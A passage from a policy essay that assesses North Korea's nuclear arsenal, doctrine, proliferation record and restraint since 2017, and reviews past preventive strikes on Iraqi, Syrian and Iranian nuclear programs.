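The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reached a similar view in its annual threat assessment of March 2026 (ODNI 2026). It described a "more confident" North Korea whose soldiers had gained combat experience fighting for Russia, but judged that the country was "likely to remain deterred by U.S. and allied forces." The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, was more alarming, calling North Korea's forces "a clear and present danger of nuclear attack on the American Homeland." The two documents are consistent if the Pentagon was describing what Kim could do and the intelligence agencies were describing what they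 expected him to do. In 2017, McMaster tended to argue from what Kim could do to what he would do.

### What Kim built in the meantime

Kim has used the years since 2017 to make his arsenal larger and more varied. He has also changed the rules for using it.

A 2013 law let North Korea use nuclear weapons to repel or retaliate for an attack by a hostile nuclear state, but only on the final order of Kim, the supreme commander. A September 2022 law widened these conditions. North Korea may now use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leadership or the command of its nuclear forces is close, even a conventional one. It may also use them to stop a war from dragging on or to take the initiative in one. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately."

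The provision for an automatic strike resembles the advance orders that Sagan had worried Kim might give. It gives Kim less reason to fire early, but it also lets someone else launch the weapons. A commander who lost contact with Pyongyang during a crisis might not know whether the Americans had attacked or a cable had failed.

North Korea has also developed tactical nuclear weapons, lower-yield warheads for battlefield use. In 2023 it published pictures of one, the Hwasan-31, and American intelligence reported North Korea's claim that the warhead would fit at least eight delivery systems, including cruise missiles and an underwater drone. Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026) cautions that nobody outside the country can verify whether any tactical weapons are ready for use.

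These warheads weaken one of the four claims behind Rice's policy, that using a nuclear weapon would end Kim's regime. Kim could expect the United States to destroy him if he destroyed Seoul. But if he were losing a war and exploded a small warhead over an airfield or an empty stretch of sea, he might hope that an American president would prefer a ceasefire to a larger nuclear exchange. Even if he were wrong, that hope would make him more likely to try it.

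Kim's long-range missiles have become harder to destroy on the ground. North Korea's ICBMs in 2017 used liquid fuel. It flew a solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18, three times in 2023 and another, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024. It showed a third, the Hwasong-20, at a parade in October 2025 but does not appear to have flown it. Solid-fuel missiles can be launched faster, so more of them might survive an American attack. That should put Kim under less pressure to fire first, and it makes a preventive attack even less practical than it was in 2017.

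Kim Jong Un's second-strike capability may still be weaker than it looks. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that he had 10 or fewer ICBMs. At a forum that November, Jeon Gyeong-ju of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean think tank, said North Korea had "assembled the appearance" of forces that could fight a limited nuclear war, but that those forces needed substantial improvement to be effective.

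On November 25, 2026, Kim toured a weapons institute and plants that make nuclear material. He said that North Korea should pay attention to using tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains" and that he would regard any attempt to deny its nuclear status as "an open declaration of war," according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour*.

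Taking this literally would be a mistake, because the United States, South Korea and Japan all still call for North Korea's complete denuclearization, so by Kim's definition they had already declared war on him. In the state media text, reprinted in Pan-African News Wire's *Respected Comrade Kim Jong Un Inspects Nuclear Materials Production* (2026), Kim also promises "infinite patience" and says that being able to retaliate "in a worst-case scenario" is enough. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told The Korea Times that Kim was raising the bar for talks. Kim would negotiate with Washington as one nuclear state with another, but no longer about giving up his weapons.

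This buildup does not prove that deterrence failed, because a policy of deterring nuclear use can succeed even if the other side builds more weapons. In The Cipher Brief's *The Strategic Failure on North Korea's Nuclear Rise*, Ambassador Joseph DeTrani wrote that the policy to "contain and deter" North Korea "didn't work," and cited its larger arsenal and its alliance with Russia. His evidence counts against the other parts of Rice's proposal, the tighter sanctions and the talks with China that she hoped would shrink the arsenal.

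### Why estimates of the arsenal differ

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many nuclear weapons it has. The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) put the arsenal at around 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, with enough material to make at least 90. In November 2025, Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) estimated that it had between 127 and 150 (Jung, 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*).

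Part of the gap between 60 and 127 comes from comparing finished weapons with the number that could be made from North Korea's nuclear material. North Korea can store uranium or plutonium without making it into weapons, so the amount of material sets only an upper limit on the number of finished weapons. Comparing Lee's lowest figure with SIPRI's 90 possible warheads removes almost half of the gap.

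Most of the remaining uncertainty is about uranium. North Korea makes its plutonium in a reactor at Yongbyon, and analysts can check overhead images for signs that it is running. Yang reports in *Why Is North Korea's Nuclear Warhead Count Only Estimated?* that South Korea's defense ministry put the plutonium stock at about 70 kilograms in its 2022 white paper. Lee thinks North Korea has 15 to 19 plutonium weapons, and 70 kilograms would be enough for that many at roughly 4 to 5 kilograms each. The other 115 to 131 weapons in his estimate use enriched uranium.

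Uranium enrichment is much harder to observe, because centrifuges fit inside ordinary-looking buildings. Outsiders have to guess how many centrifuges are inside, how well they work and how many months a year they run. If one analyst assumes twice as many working centrifuges as another, his estimate of newly enriched uranium will be about twice as large. Lee based his estimate on known production rates and the recent expansion of the plants. SIPRI also considers the missiles that outsiders can see and North Korea's testing history, and warns that its sources are limited and sometimes biased.

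The number of weapons North Korea could build also depends on their design, because the same stock of material could make a few powerful thermonuclear weapons or a larger number of simple ones. The Asia Business Daily's *US Nuclear Research Institute Estimates North Korea Has About 45 Nuclear Weapons* describes an earlier estimate by another institute that ranged from 35 to 65 depending on the type.

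Politicians have added to the confusion. In August 2026, a day after Trump gave his figure of 57, South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 weapons. i24NEWS reported that he first said the estimate was based on how much plutonium North Korea had produced. That can hardly be right, since 70 kilograms of plutonium would provide less than a kilogram for each of 80 weapons. Ahn later said the figure came from private researchers and he could not officially confirm it.

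Almost everyone agrees that the arsenal is growing. According to Yang's *North Korea's Nuclear Warhead Stockpile Quantity*, SIPRI estimated 20 warheads in 2022. Its estimate four years later was 60. Lee expects about 200 by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040. Forecasts have sometimes been much higher than the estimates, though. In 2021 the RAND Corporation and the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, thought North Korea could have as many as 242 by 2027 (The Korea Times, *North Korea could have up to 242 nuclear weapons by 2027*, 2021).

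Which estimate is right matters less to someone considering a preventive attack. At the 90 percent success rate assumed earlier, American forces would have about a 0.2 percent chance of destroying all the warheads if there were 60, and practically no chance if there were 150. On average, six warheads would survive in the first case and 15 in the second, and in either case the survivors could kill an enormous number of people.

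### What nine years without nuclear use can prove

Nine years without a nuclear attack are evidence that Rice was right, but the strength of that evidence can be calculated, and it is less than most people would guess.

Let *r* be the chance that Kim uses a nuclear weapon in any given year, and assume for the moment that it stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through nine years without nuclear use is then

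(1 − *r*)⁹

A common statistical standard is to reject a value of *r* if it would have made the actual outcome less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an *r* of about 28 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the record excludes only annual risks above that level. A risk of 10 percent a year would make nuclear use almost certain within thirty years, but there would still have been a 39 percent chance of no nuclear use by now.

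The chance of nine quiet years was 96 percent if the risk was 0.5 percent a year, and 39 percent if it was 10 percent a year. The record therefore favors the lower risk by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who found both equally plausible in 2017 should now be about 71 percent sure of the lower one, but someone who was 90 percent sure of the higher one should still be 78 percent sure of it.

The record is even weaker evidence about the risks on which the case for preventive war depended. In the earlier example of a war with a one-in-four chance of going nuclear, the annual risk of later nuclear use had to be almost 2 percent or higher for war to save lives on average. If the war was sure to stay conventional, the threshold was about 0.24 percent. Nine years without nuclear use had an 84 percent chance at the higher risk and a 98 percent chance at the lower, so the record favors the lower risk by only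 about 1.2 to 1. Excluding an annual risk of 2 percent at the same level of confidence would take nearly 150 years without nuclear use.

The strongest claims of 2017 have fared worse. If Kim did not care whether America destroyed him, the annual risk of his using a nuclear weapon should have been very high. At 30 percent a year, the chance that he would have gone this long without using one is only 4 percent.

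Starting the count in October 2006 gives somewhat better evidence. Twenty years without nuclear use rule out annual risks above about 14 percent. Such a run is also more than 7 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.5 percent as if it is 10 percent. But this period includes years when North Korea may have had no bomb it could deliver, and years when Kim Jong Il was in charge rather than Kim Jong Un.

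A bigger problem is the assumption that the risk is the same every year. If the National Intelligence Council is right, the risk is very low in ordinary years and much higher when Kim thinks his regime is about to fall. He has probably had little reason to think so since the war scares of 2017 and early 2018. The record may therefore contain one serious crisis and a long period when almost any ruler would have refrained from using nuclear weapons. Getting through one crisis is weak evidence that such crises are unlikely to end in nuclear use, because it would happen half the time even if the risk in each were 50 percent.

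The risk may also be rising as North Korea builds more weapons and widens the conditions for using them, in which case the early years are a poor basis for predicting later ones. Or it may be falling, because a ruler who expects his missiles to survive an attack has less reason to fire them in a panic.

### Other explanations for Kim's restraint

Even if the risk has been low, Rice's kind of deterrence may not be the reason. Some of Trump's supporters would credit his 2017 threats. Kim did stop testing ICBMs and nuclear devices after that autumn, and he met Trump in Singapore the next June. But he had also just announced that his nuclear force was complete, so he may have stopped because he had what he needed for the time being. And if he had held back mainly because he feared a preventive attack, we would expect him to have become more violent as that fear faded. He resumed ICBM tests in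 2022 but not lethal attacks.

The summits of 2018 and 2019 explain the pause in tests better than they explain the lack of attacks. The talks broke down in 2019, and the North made no clear lethal attacks on the South afterward. Earlier contact with the North had not prevented such attacks either. The Heritage Foundation's *The Cheonan* points out that secret talks were making progress when the Cheonan sank in March 2010, and that South Korean officials were secretly meeting North Korean officials in the month of the Yeonpyeong shelling.

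Sanctions are an even weaker explanation. If they had been restraining Kim by keeping him poor, he should have become more aggressive as his income recovered. ODNI reported that trade, arms sales to Russia and cybercrime had raised his foreign currency revenue to its highest level since before extensive sanctions, which it dates to 2018. Gabbard (2026) told the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone. This income may even have helped keep the peace. Victor Cha had argued that Kim would be most dangerous when he had little to lose, and Kim now has more to lose than in 2017.

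South Korea's own threats may deserve some of the credit. Many South Koreans thought their army had responded feebly to the shelling of Yeonpyeong. The defense minister resigned, and his successor promised to answer another such attack with air strikes. The timing fits, since the lethal attacks stopped after 2010, years before the first ICBM test. This is still deterrence, but South Korea was threatening to bomb artillery positions, which is very different from the American threat to annihilate the country.

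China is the outside influence most likely to explain why North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since 2017. According to ODNI, relations between the two countries had cooled because Beijing opposed North Korea's nuclear and missile tests, and Kim took steps in 2025 to repair the relationship. A seventh nuclear test would put that progress at risk. Kim may also have enough data from earlier tests, or expect technical help from Russia.

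Mizokami suggested that North Korea has been calm because Kim does not want a crisis while he is still improving his weapons. If so, he may become more aggressive when he thinks they are good enough. The National Intelligence Council also expected him to consider riskier coercion as his arsenal improved. The Defense Intelligence Agency thinks North Korea could have 50 ICBMs by 2035. Attacks on the South should become more common as Kim approaches that number if Mizokami is right, but stay rare if Kim simply fears retaliation.

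## Has North Korea spread nuclear weapons?

Kim can spread nuclear weapons without using them. He could supply weapons, material or know-how to another state or group, as McMaster warned in 2017, or his arsenal could make South Korea and Japan want nuclear weapons too. Rice meant to prevent sales by threatening to punish them. Her promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally also gave South Korea and Japan less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

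### The reactor in Syria

North Korea's most serious known nuclear export was a reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before it began operating. The American government kept quiet for seven months because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. Intelligence officials then set out their evidence in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

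They thought North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians probably began working together as early as 1997. Senior people from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, made several visits before construction began in 2001. In 2002 North Korea was buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part that fits a gas-cooled reactor. In 2006 one of its nuclear organizations reportedly took part in a shipment from North Korea, probably to al-Kibar. North Korean advisers also seem to have helped Syria assess the damage after the Israeli strike.

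The officials had dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building. The tubes for fuel and control rods were arranged much as they are at Yongbyon, and only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the building's outline, which resembled Yongbyon's. Another photograph showed Chon Chibu, who ran Yongbyon's fuel plant, beside the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in front of a car with Syrian license plates.

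A reactor of this type runs on natural uranium, so Syria would not have needed to enrich any. As a rule of thumb, it makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Yongbyon reactor produces 25 megawatts, and the Syrian one was about the same size. If it had run 70 percent of the time, it would have made 25 × 0.9 × 365 × 0.7 grams, or about 5.7 kilograms a year, enough for roughly one bomb.

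One reporter at the briefing pointed out that the design went back to Calder Hall, a British reactor whose plans had been available for decades, so Syria could have copied it without help. That makes the resemblance weaker evidence of North Korean help, but it does not explain the visits and the cargo. Even so, American intelligence had only medium confidence at the time of the strike that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor. Its confidence later rose, partly because of what North Korea did after the strike.

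The officials believed the plutonium was for weapons, but with low confidence. They had found no plant near al-Kibar that could separate plutonium from used fuel, and they could not say where the reactor's fuel would come from. They were much surer that North Korea's motive was cash. They had considered and rejected the idea that the reactor was meant to make plutonium for North Korea itself.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Inspectors had found uranium particles at the site. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, but their shape and distribution made that unlikely. The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said they supplied a water treatment plant, but they were not connected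 to it until after the bombing. On North Korea's role, however, the agency reported only that others had alleged it and that Syria denied it.

Much more came out after rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. In August 2026 the new government showed inspectors about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear* (2026). The inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the uranium. They also visited a site where Syria had planned to separate plutonium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that Syria had made the fuel itself.

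These discoveries strengthen the case that the plutonium was for weapons, but they only partly fill the gaps American officials admitted in 2008. The published accounts do not explain where the uranium came from or how far Syria got with its plans to separate plutonium. The one North Korean visitor the officials identified ran a plant that makes reactor fuel, so North Korea may have helped Syria with the fuel as well as the reactor, though the IAEA has not said so.

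The agency is unlikely to settle the question. Its director, Rafael Grossi, said that nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*), and its board closed the Syrian case two days later. Zappei and Colborne also quote the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear proliferation, which thought the new findings left gaps in what is known about the project's full scope and Syria's cooperation with North Korea. The public evidence against North Korea is therefore still mostly what American intelligence released in 2008.

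### What the Syrian case says about threats

Kim Jong Il authorized the Syrian project, which ended ten years before Rice wrote her article, so it cannot show how Kim Jong Un behaves under a policy like hers. Both sides of the 2017 debate also already knew about it. But it is good evidence that a North Korean government will sell the means of making plutonium if it needs money.

It is also the only case in which an American president threatened to punish a nuclear transfer while North Korea was secretly making one. On October 9, 2006, after the North's first nuclear test, George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. By then, construction in Syria had been under way for about five years. North Korean nuclear officials were in the area in early and late 2007, so the warning did not make them leave.

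The United States did very little to punish North Korea after finding out about the Syrian reactor. It was negotiating over North Korea's own program, and congressional aides quoted in The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) said the administration seemed to be releasing the intelligence to "inoculate" those talks against critics. In October 2008, six months after publicly accusing North Korea, the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Syria bore the loss when Israel destroyed the reactor, and North Korea presumably kept whatever Syria had already paid.

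*Why we must break the Syria-North Korea WMD trade*, a 2018 post on freekorea.us, a blog critical of North Korea, argued that by ignoring such sales the United States was teaching Pyongyang "that our threats of deterrence are empty." This is a fair criticism of the threat to punish transfers, but it goes too far if it includes the threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which the Syrian case did not test. Rice's red line would not have helped, because she drew it at nuclear weapons, which do not include reactors.

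### Libya and the missile trade

The evidence that North Korea supplied Libya is weaker. When Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program, he handed over containers of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. In February 2005 The New York Times reported that American scientists were almost certain the uranium came from North Korea. They had no North Korean uranium to compare it with and reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other countries. Traces of plutonium on a container also resembled material from Yongbyon.

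The following month The Washington Post reported that North Korea had actually sold the material to Pakistan, whose nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan was supplying Libya. According to the Post's sources, the American government had no evidence that the North Koreans knew where it would end up. If so, North Korea still sold uranium to a foreign weapons program, but deterring it from dealing with Libya would not have prevented the sale.

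North Korea's missile sales are much better documented. It sold Scud missiles to Iran during the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, and its larger Nodong became the basis of Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri. Syria, Egypt and Yemen also bought missiles from it. In December 2002 Spanish and American forces stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, then let it go because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo.

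A country that buys missiles gains a way to deliver a nuclear bomb, but it still has to make the bomb. American officials said in 2008 that they knew of no nuclear connection between North Korea and Iran, though the missile connection was "robust." According to the blog Law in Action, UN investigators later reported that North Korean missile technicians had visited Syria. In 2021 the investigators reported a member state's claim that North Korea and Iran had resumed cooperating on long-range missiles.

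### Arms for Russia

No government or international body appears to have publicly confirmed that North Korea has transferred a nuclear weapon, fissile material or enrichment technology to anyone since 2017. North Korea's largest known arms exports in that period have been conventional weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine.

Eleven governments that monitor sanctions on North Korea estimated in May 2025 that it had sent Russia up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024 alone, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. About 11,000 North Korean soldiers went to Russia's Kursk region in the autumn of 2024, and several thousand more followed. By September 2025, South Korea's intelligence service estimated that about 2,000 had died. North Koreans also work in Russian drone factories, according to a joint statement by the eleven governments in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

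Kim and Vladimir Putin signed a mutual defense treaty in Pyongyang on June 19, 2024. If a third state invades either country, the other must send military help without delay and with all the means it has. The treaty also provides for cooperation on space and peaceful nuclear energy.

Less is known about what Russia has given in return. The eleven governments said Russia had supplied air defense and jamming equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil, and that Russian data on how the missiles performed in Ukraine had helped North Korea improve their guidance. The South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo reported in September 2025 that Russia might have supplied reactor modules from decommissioned submarines, but officials in Seoul had not confirmed it. In October 2026 the European Union sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities for allegedly contributing to the North's weapons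 programs (Reddy 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*).

If these accounts are right, the most worrying transfers of recent years may have gone into North Korea rather than out of it. Russian money also gives Kim less reason to sell nuclear technology. North Korea helped Syria for cash, which it can now get elsewhere. The eleven governments estimate that its workers abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia, earned the country between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, in addition to its income from stolen cryptocurrency and shell sales. The incentive could return if the war in Ukraine ends and Russia stops buying.

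### Who is still looking?

From 2009, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how North Korea was evading sanctions. The panel included Chinese and Russian members and could question governments on the Council's behalf. Its 2017 report described a North Korean agent's online offer to sell lithium-6, which is used in thermonuclear weapons.

The Council had to renew the panel every year, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. Russia did so in March 2024, while it was buying North Korean arms. China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, but Worldcrunch wrote at the time that there would soon be "no one left to verify their application."

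The eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. The team gets its information from its members' governments and open sources, and it cannot independently verify every media report it uses, according to its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). It asks the countries it intends to name for responses, and it notified 35 of them before publishing that report. But it has no Russian or Chinese member, and North Korea called the report a fabrication, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

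The absence of a confirmed nuclear sale is weaker evidence that none took place if fewer people are looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 10 percent chance that North Korea has made such a sale since 2017. If monitors would have found and published a sale 60 percent of the time, the lack of a report lowers that chance to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4 percent. If they would have done so only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

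The loss of the panel probably matters less for detecting secret nuclear deals than for monitoring coal, oil and labor. National intelligence agencies found the Syrian reactor, and they are still working. But they identified it only about ten years after the cooperation began, so if Kim made a similar deal in 2020, outsiders might not know about it yet. *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (Pescali 2026) also cites the panel's absence as a reason to doubt that anyone will finish tracing North Korea's role in Syria.

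### Why a sale is harder to deter than an attack

American satellites would detect a North Korean missile launch almost at once, so a president would know whom to blame for a nuclear attack. If Kim sold centrifuges, there might be nothing to detect for years. Suppose a sale would earn him *B*, and full American punishment would cost him *L*. He should refuse the sale if

*q* × *c* × *L* > *B*

where *q* is the chance that the United States can prove the sale, and *c* is the chance that it then carries out its threat. After a missile attack on Los Angeles, both would be close to 1. For a secret sale of enrichment equipment, *q* might be 40 percent and *c* only 5 percent, since few presidents would start a nuclear war over centrifuges. The threat of annihilation would then weigh on Kim only as much as a 2 percent chance of losing everything.

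A milder threat can work better if the president is more likely to carry it out. If the punishment were a tenth as severe but the president carried it out 60 percent of the time, it would weigh as much as a 2.4 percent chance of losing everything. Threatening to seize ships or cut off banks may therefore deter an equipment sale at least as well as threatening to destroy the country, and it is much less dangerous if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

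The evidence could well be uncertain. Laboratories can trace plutonium or uranium by its isotopes and impurities, but they need samples from the suspected source. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon in 1992, but they have never had any from most of North Korea's enrichment program. The Libyan uranium shows that analysts can be nearly certain where material came from without knowing who sold it to whom.

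Kim would find it harder to conceal his role if he gave a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that investigators had identified the group responsible for nearly all of the deadliest past terrorist attacks on the United States and its allies. Few groups have state sponsors, and few sponsors have nuclear material, so the list of suspects after a nuclear explosion would be short.

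### South Korea's interest in a bomb

Most South Koreans tell pollsters they want their country to have nuclear weapons. In a December 2021 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 1,500 South Koreans, 71 percent supported developing them. Offered a choice between a South Korean arsenal and American weapons based in the country, 67 percent chose their own and 9 percent the American ones. The Asan Institute found 76 percent support for an independent arsenal in March 2025, the highest since it began asking.

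Kim's missiles don't explain all of this support. Asan had already found majority support in 2010, seven years before his first ICBM. In the Chicago Council survey, only 23 percent of supporters gave North Korea as their main reason. More cited other threats or their country's prestige.

The answers also depend on whether the question mentions consequences. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a government think tank, found about 60 percent support for nuclear weapons in 2023, but less than 40 percent when it raised possibilities such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. In early 2024, Victor Cha surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and business people, who would have to deal with any sanctions, for CSIS. Only 34 percent favored nuclear weapons, and 53 percent opposed them.

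In January 2023 President Yoon said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew worse. The United States responded that April with the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group to give South Korea a regular part in discussions of American nuclear planning and promised more visible deployments. In exchange, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Nonproliferation Treaty. In July an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan, the first such visit to South Korea in about four decades.

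South Korea has since moved closer to being able to build nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2025 Trump approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement that November, the United States agreed to help find fuel for them and supported a process that would lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for peaceful purposes. President Lee Jae-myung said the submarines would carry only conventional weapons. But plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so having them would let South Korea build a bomb much sooner after deciding to.

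### Japan's debate

Japan has been more cautious. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them into the country. But before Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, she questioned the ban on bringing them in, because it might stop American nuclear-armed ships from entering Japanese ports in a crisis. That November she declined to say whether a new national security strategy, planned for the end of 2026, would keep all three promises.

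In December 2025 an official in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The remark caused an outcry, and the government's spokesman said the policy had not changed. A Japanese bomb would partly replace the American guarantee, whereas letting an American ship into port would strengthen it. Japan could probably build a bomb faster than South Korea because it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, though most of that is in Britain and France. North Korea is only part of Japan's motive, because China has a far larger arsenal.

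### How much the American guarantee explains

Neither South Korea nor Japan is known to have built a nuclear weapon. American protection is probably part of the reason, as South Korea's history suggests. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew an American division. In 1976 he gave up buying a French plant for separating plutonium, after the United States threatened the whole relationship over it. So the alliance restrained South Korea partly by making it safer and partly because the United States could threaten to withdraw its support.

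South Korea has other reasons to hold back. It gets about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and imports the fuel, so suppliers could do great damage by cutting off fuel if it left the Nonproliferation Treaty. In Japan, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki might keep a government from building a bomb even without American protection. Nobody can say how much each of these reasons matters, because neither country has been without the American guarantee.

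Each ICBM Kim has built has made the guarantee to South Korea more dangerous for the United States. The submarine visits that convince South Korea of the guarantee can also alarm Kim. A South Korean nuclear arsenal might relieve the United States of some of this burden, but only if South Korea could finish it without provoking the attack that Garlauskas feared.

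## What happened where force was used on a nuclear program?

No government has bombed North Korea to stop its nuclear program, but attacks on three other countries show what this kind of force can achieve. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, then went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, so attacking them was less dangerous than attacking North Korea would have been in 2017.

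### Iraq

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said he had stopped Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to test that claim in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program for Begin to stop, and that his attack caused Saddam to start one. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she explains that Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a better reactor without inspectors. So Begin was mostly wrong about the reactor, but he had some reason to worry about where Iraq was heading.

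After the raid, Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the nuclear center where Osirak had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The new program was secret and relied on enriched uranium, a slower and harder route than plutonium. Iraq also lost its main supplier, France, which refused to help its nuclear program again (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). Despite these setbacks and what Braut-Hegghammer calls "gross inefficiencies," Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

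Whether the raid succeeded depends on when it is judged. Suppose a country has a 30 percent chance of deciding to build a bomb and would need two years to do it, and an attack raises the chance to 60 percent and the time to eight years. After five years the attack looks like a success because the country can't have a bomb yet, but after ten it looks like a mistake because the country is twice as likely to have one as it would have been without the attack.

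Iraq never got that far, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition went to war with him. The coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear plants with limited success, since it did not know where many of them were. UN inspectors who entered after the war were surprised at how much they found. Dismantling what Saddam had built after the raid took a military defeat and years of inspections.

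### Syria

George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build at al-Kibar, because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Israel bombed it and kept quiet afterward so that Bashar al-Assad could pretend nothing much had happened. Assad did not retaliate. He had the ruins cleared and put up another building on the site.

Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild the reactor. Even The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which argues that such attacks encourage countries to seek the bomb, accepts that Syria did not resume its program. Syria had put nearly all of the program in one building and needed foreign help to replace it. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State, a jihadist group, later held the territory around al-Kibar. If Syria had had a working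 reactor there, the group could have captured it.

Syria is therefore the best case for prevention, although the uranium metal that its new government revealed in 2026 complicates that case. Assad kept the metal hidden for the rest of his rule, which suggests that he could no longer make plutonium but may still have wanted to.

### What the wider record shows

Such attacks are more common than these two famous raids suggest. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when countries targeted nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons. Most were part of a wider war. For example, Norwegian saboteurs and Allied aircraft attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear project, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactors in the 1980s.

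Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the attacks on nuclear programs they could find since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but didn't. In *Attacking the Atom*, they found that some attacks slowed the target's program. In these cases, the attacker either had good intelligence about a program concentrated in one place, or scared off foreign suppliers the target needed. In 2012, they applied these findings to Iran and expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some that nobody knew about, and could rebuild with its own engineers.

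Their results probably overstate how well preventive attack works. Governments tend to bomb targets they think they can destroy, so past attacks are a poor guide to how an attack on a harder target, such as North Korea, would have gone. The sample is also small, and in the wartime cases the effect of bombing a laboratory is hard to separate from the effect of losing the war.

Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the outcome depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again is too expensive, but one that can already make its own nuclear material will recover faster, and the attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a bomb. She therefore thought an attack on Iran might speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Iraq doesn't fit this pattern well, because by her own account its program had hardly begun when it was attacked in 1981, and the country responded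 by trying much harder.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran was much further along than Iraq or Syria had been. It had thousands of centrifuges, including some inside a mountain at Fordow, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent. That spring, however, American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, bombing nuclear facilities and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On June 22 American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and the enrichment site at Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex near Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. The fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran's government said more than 1,000 Iranians had died.

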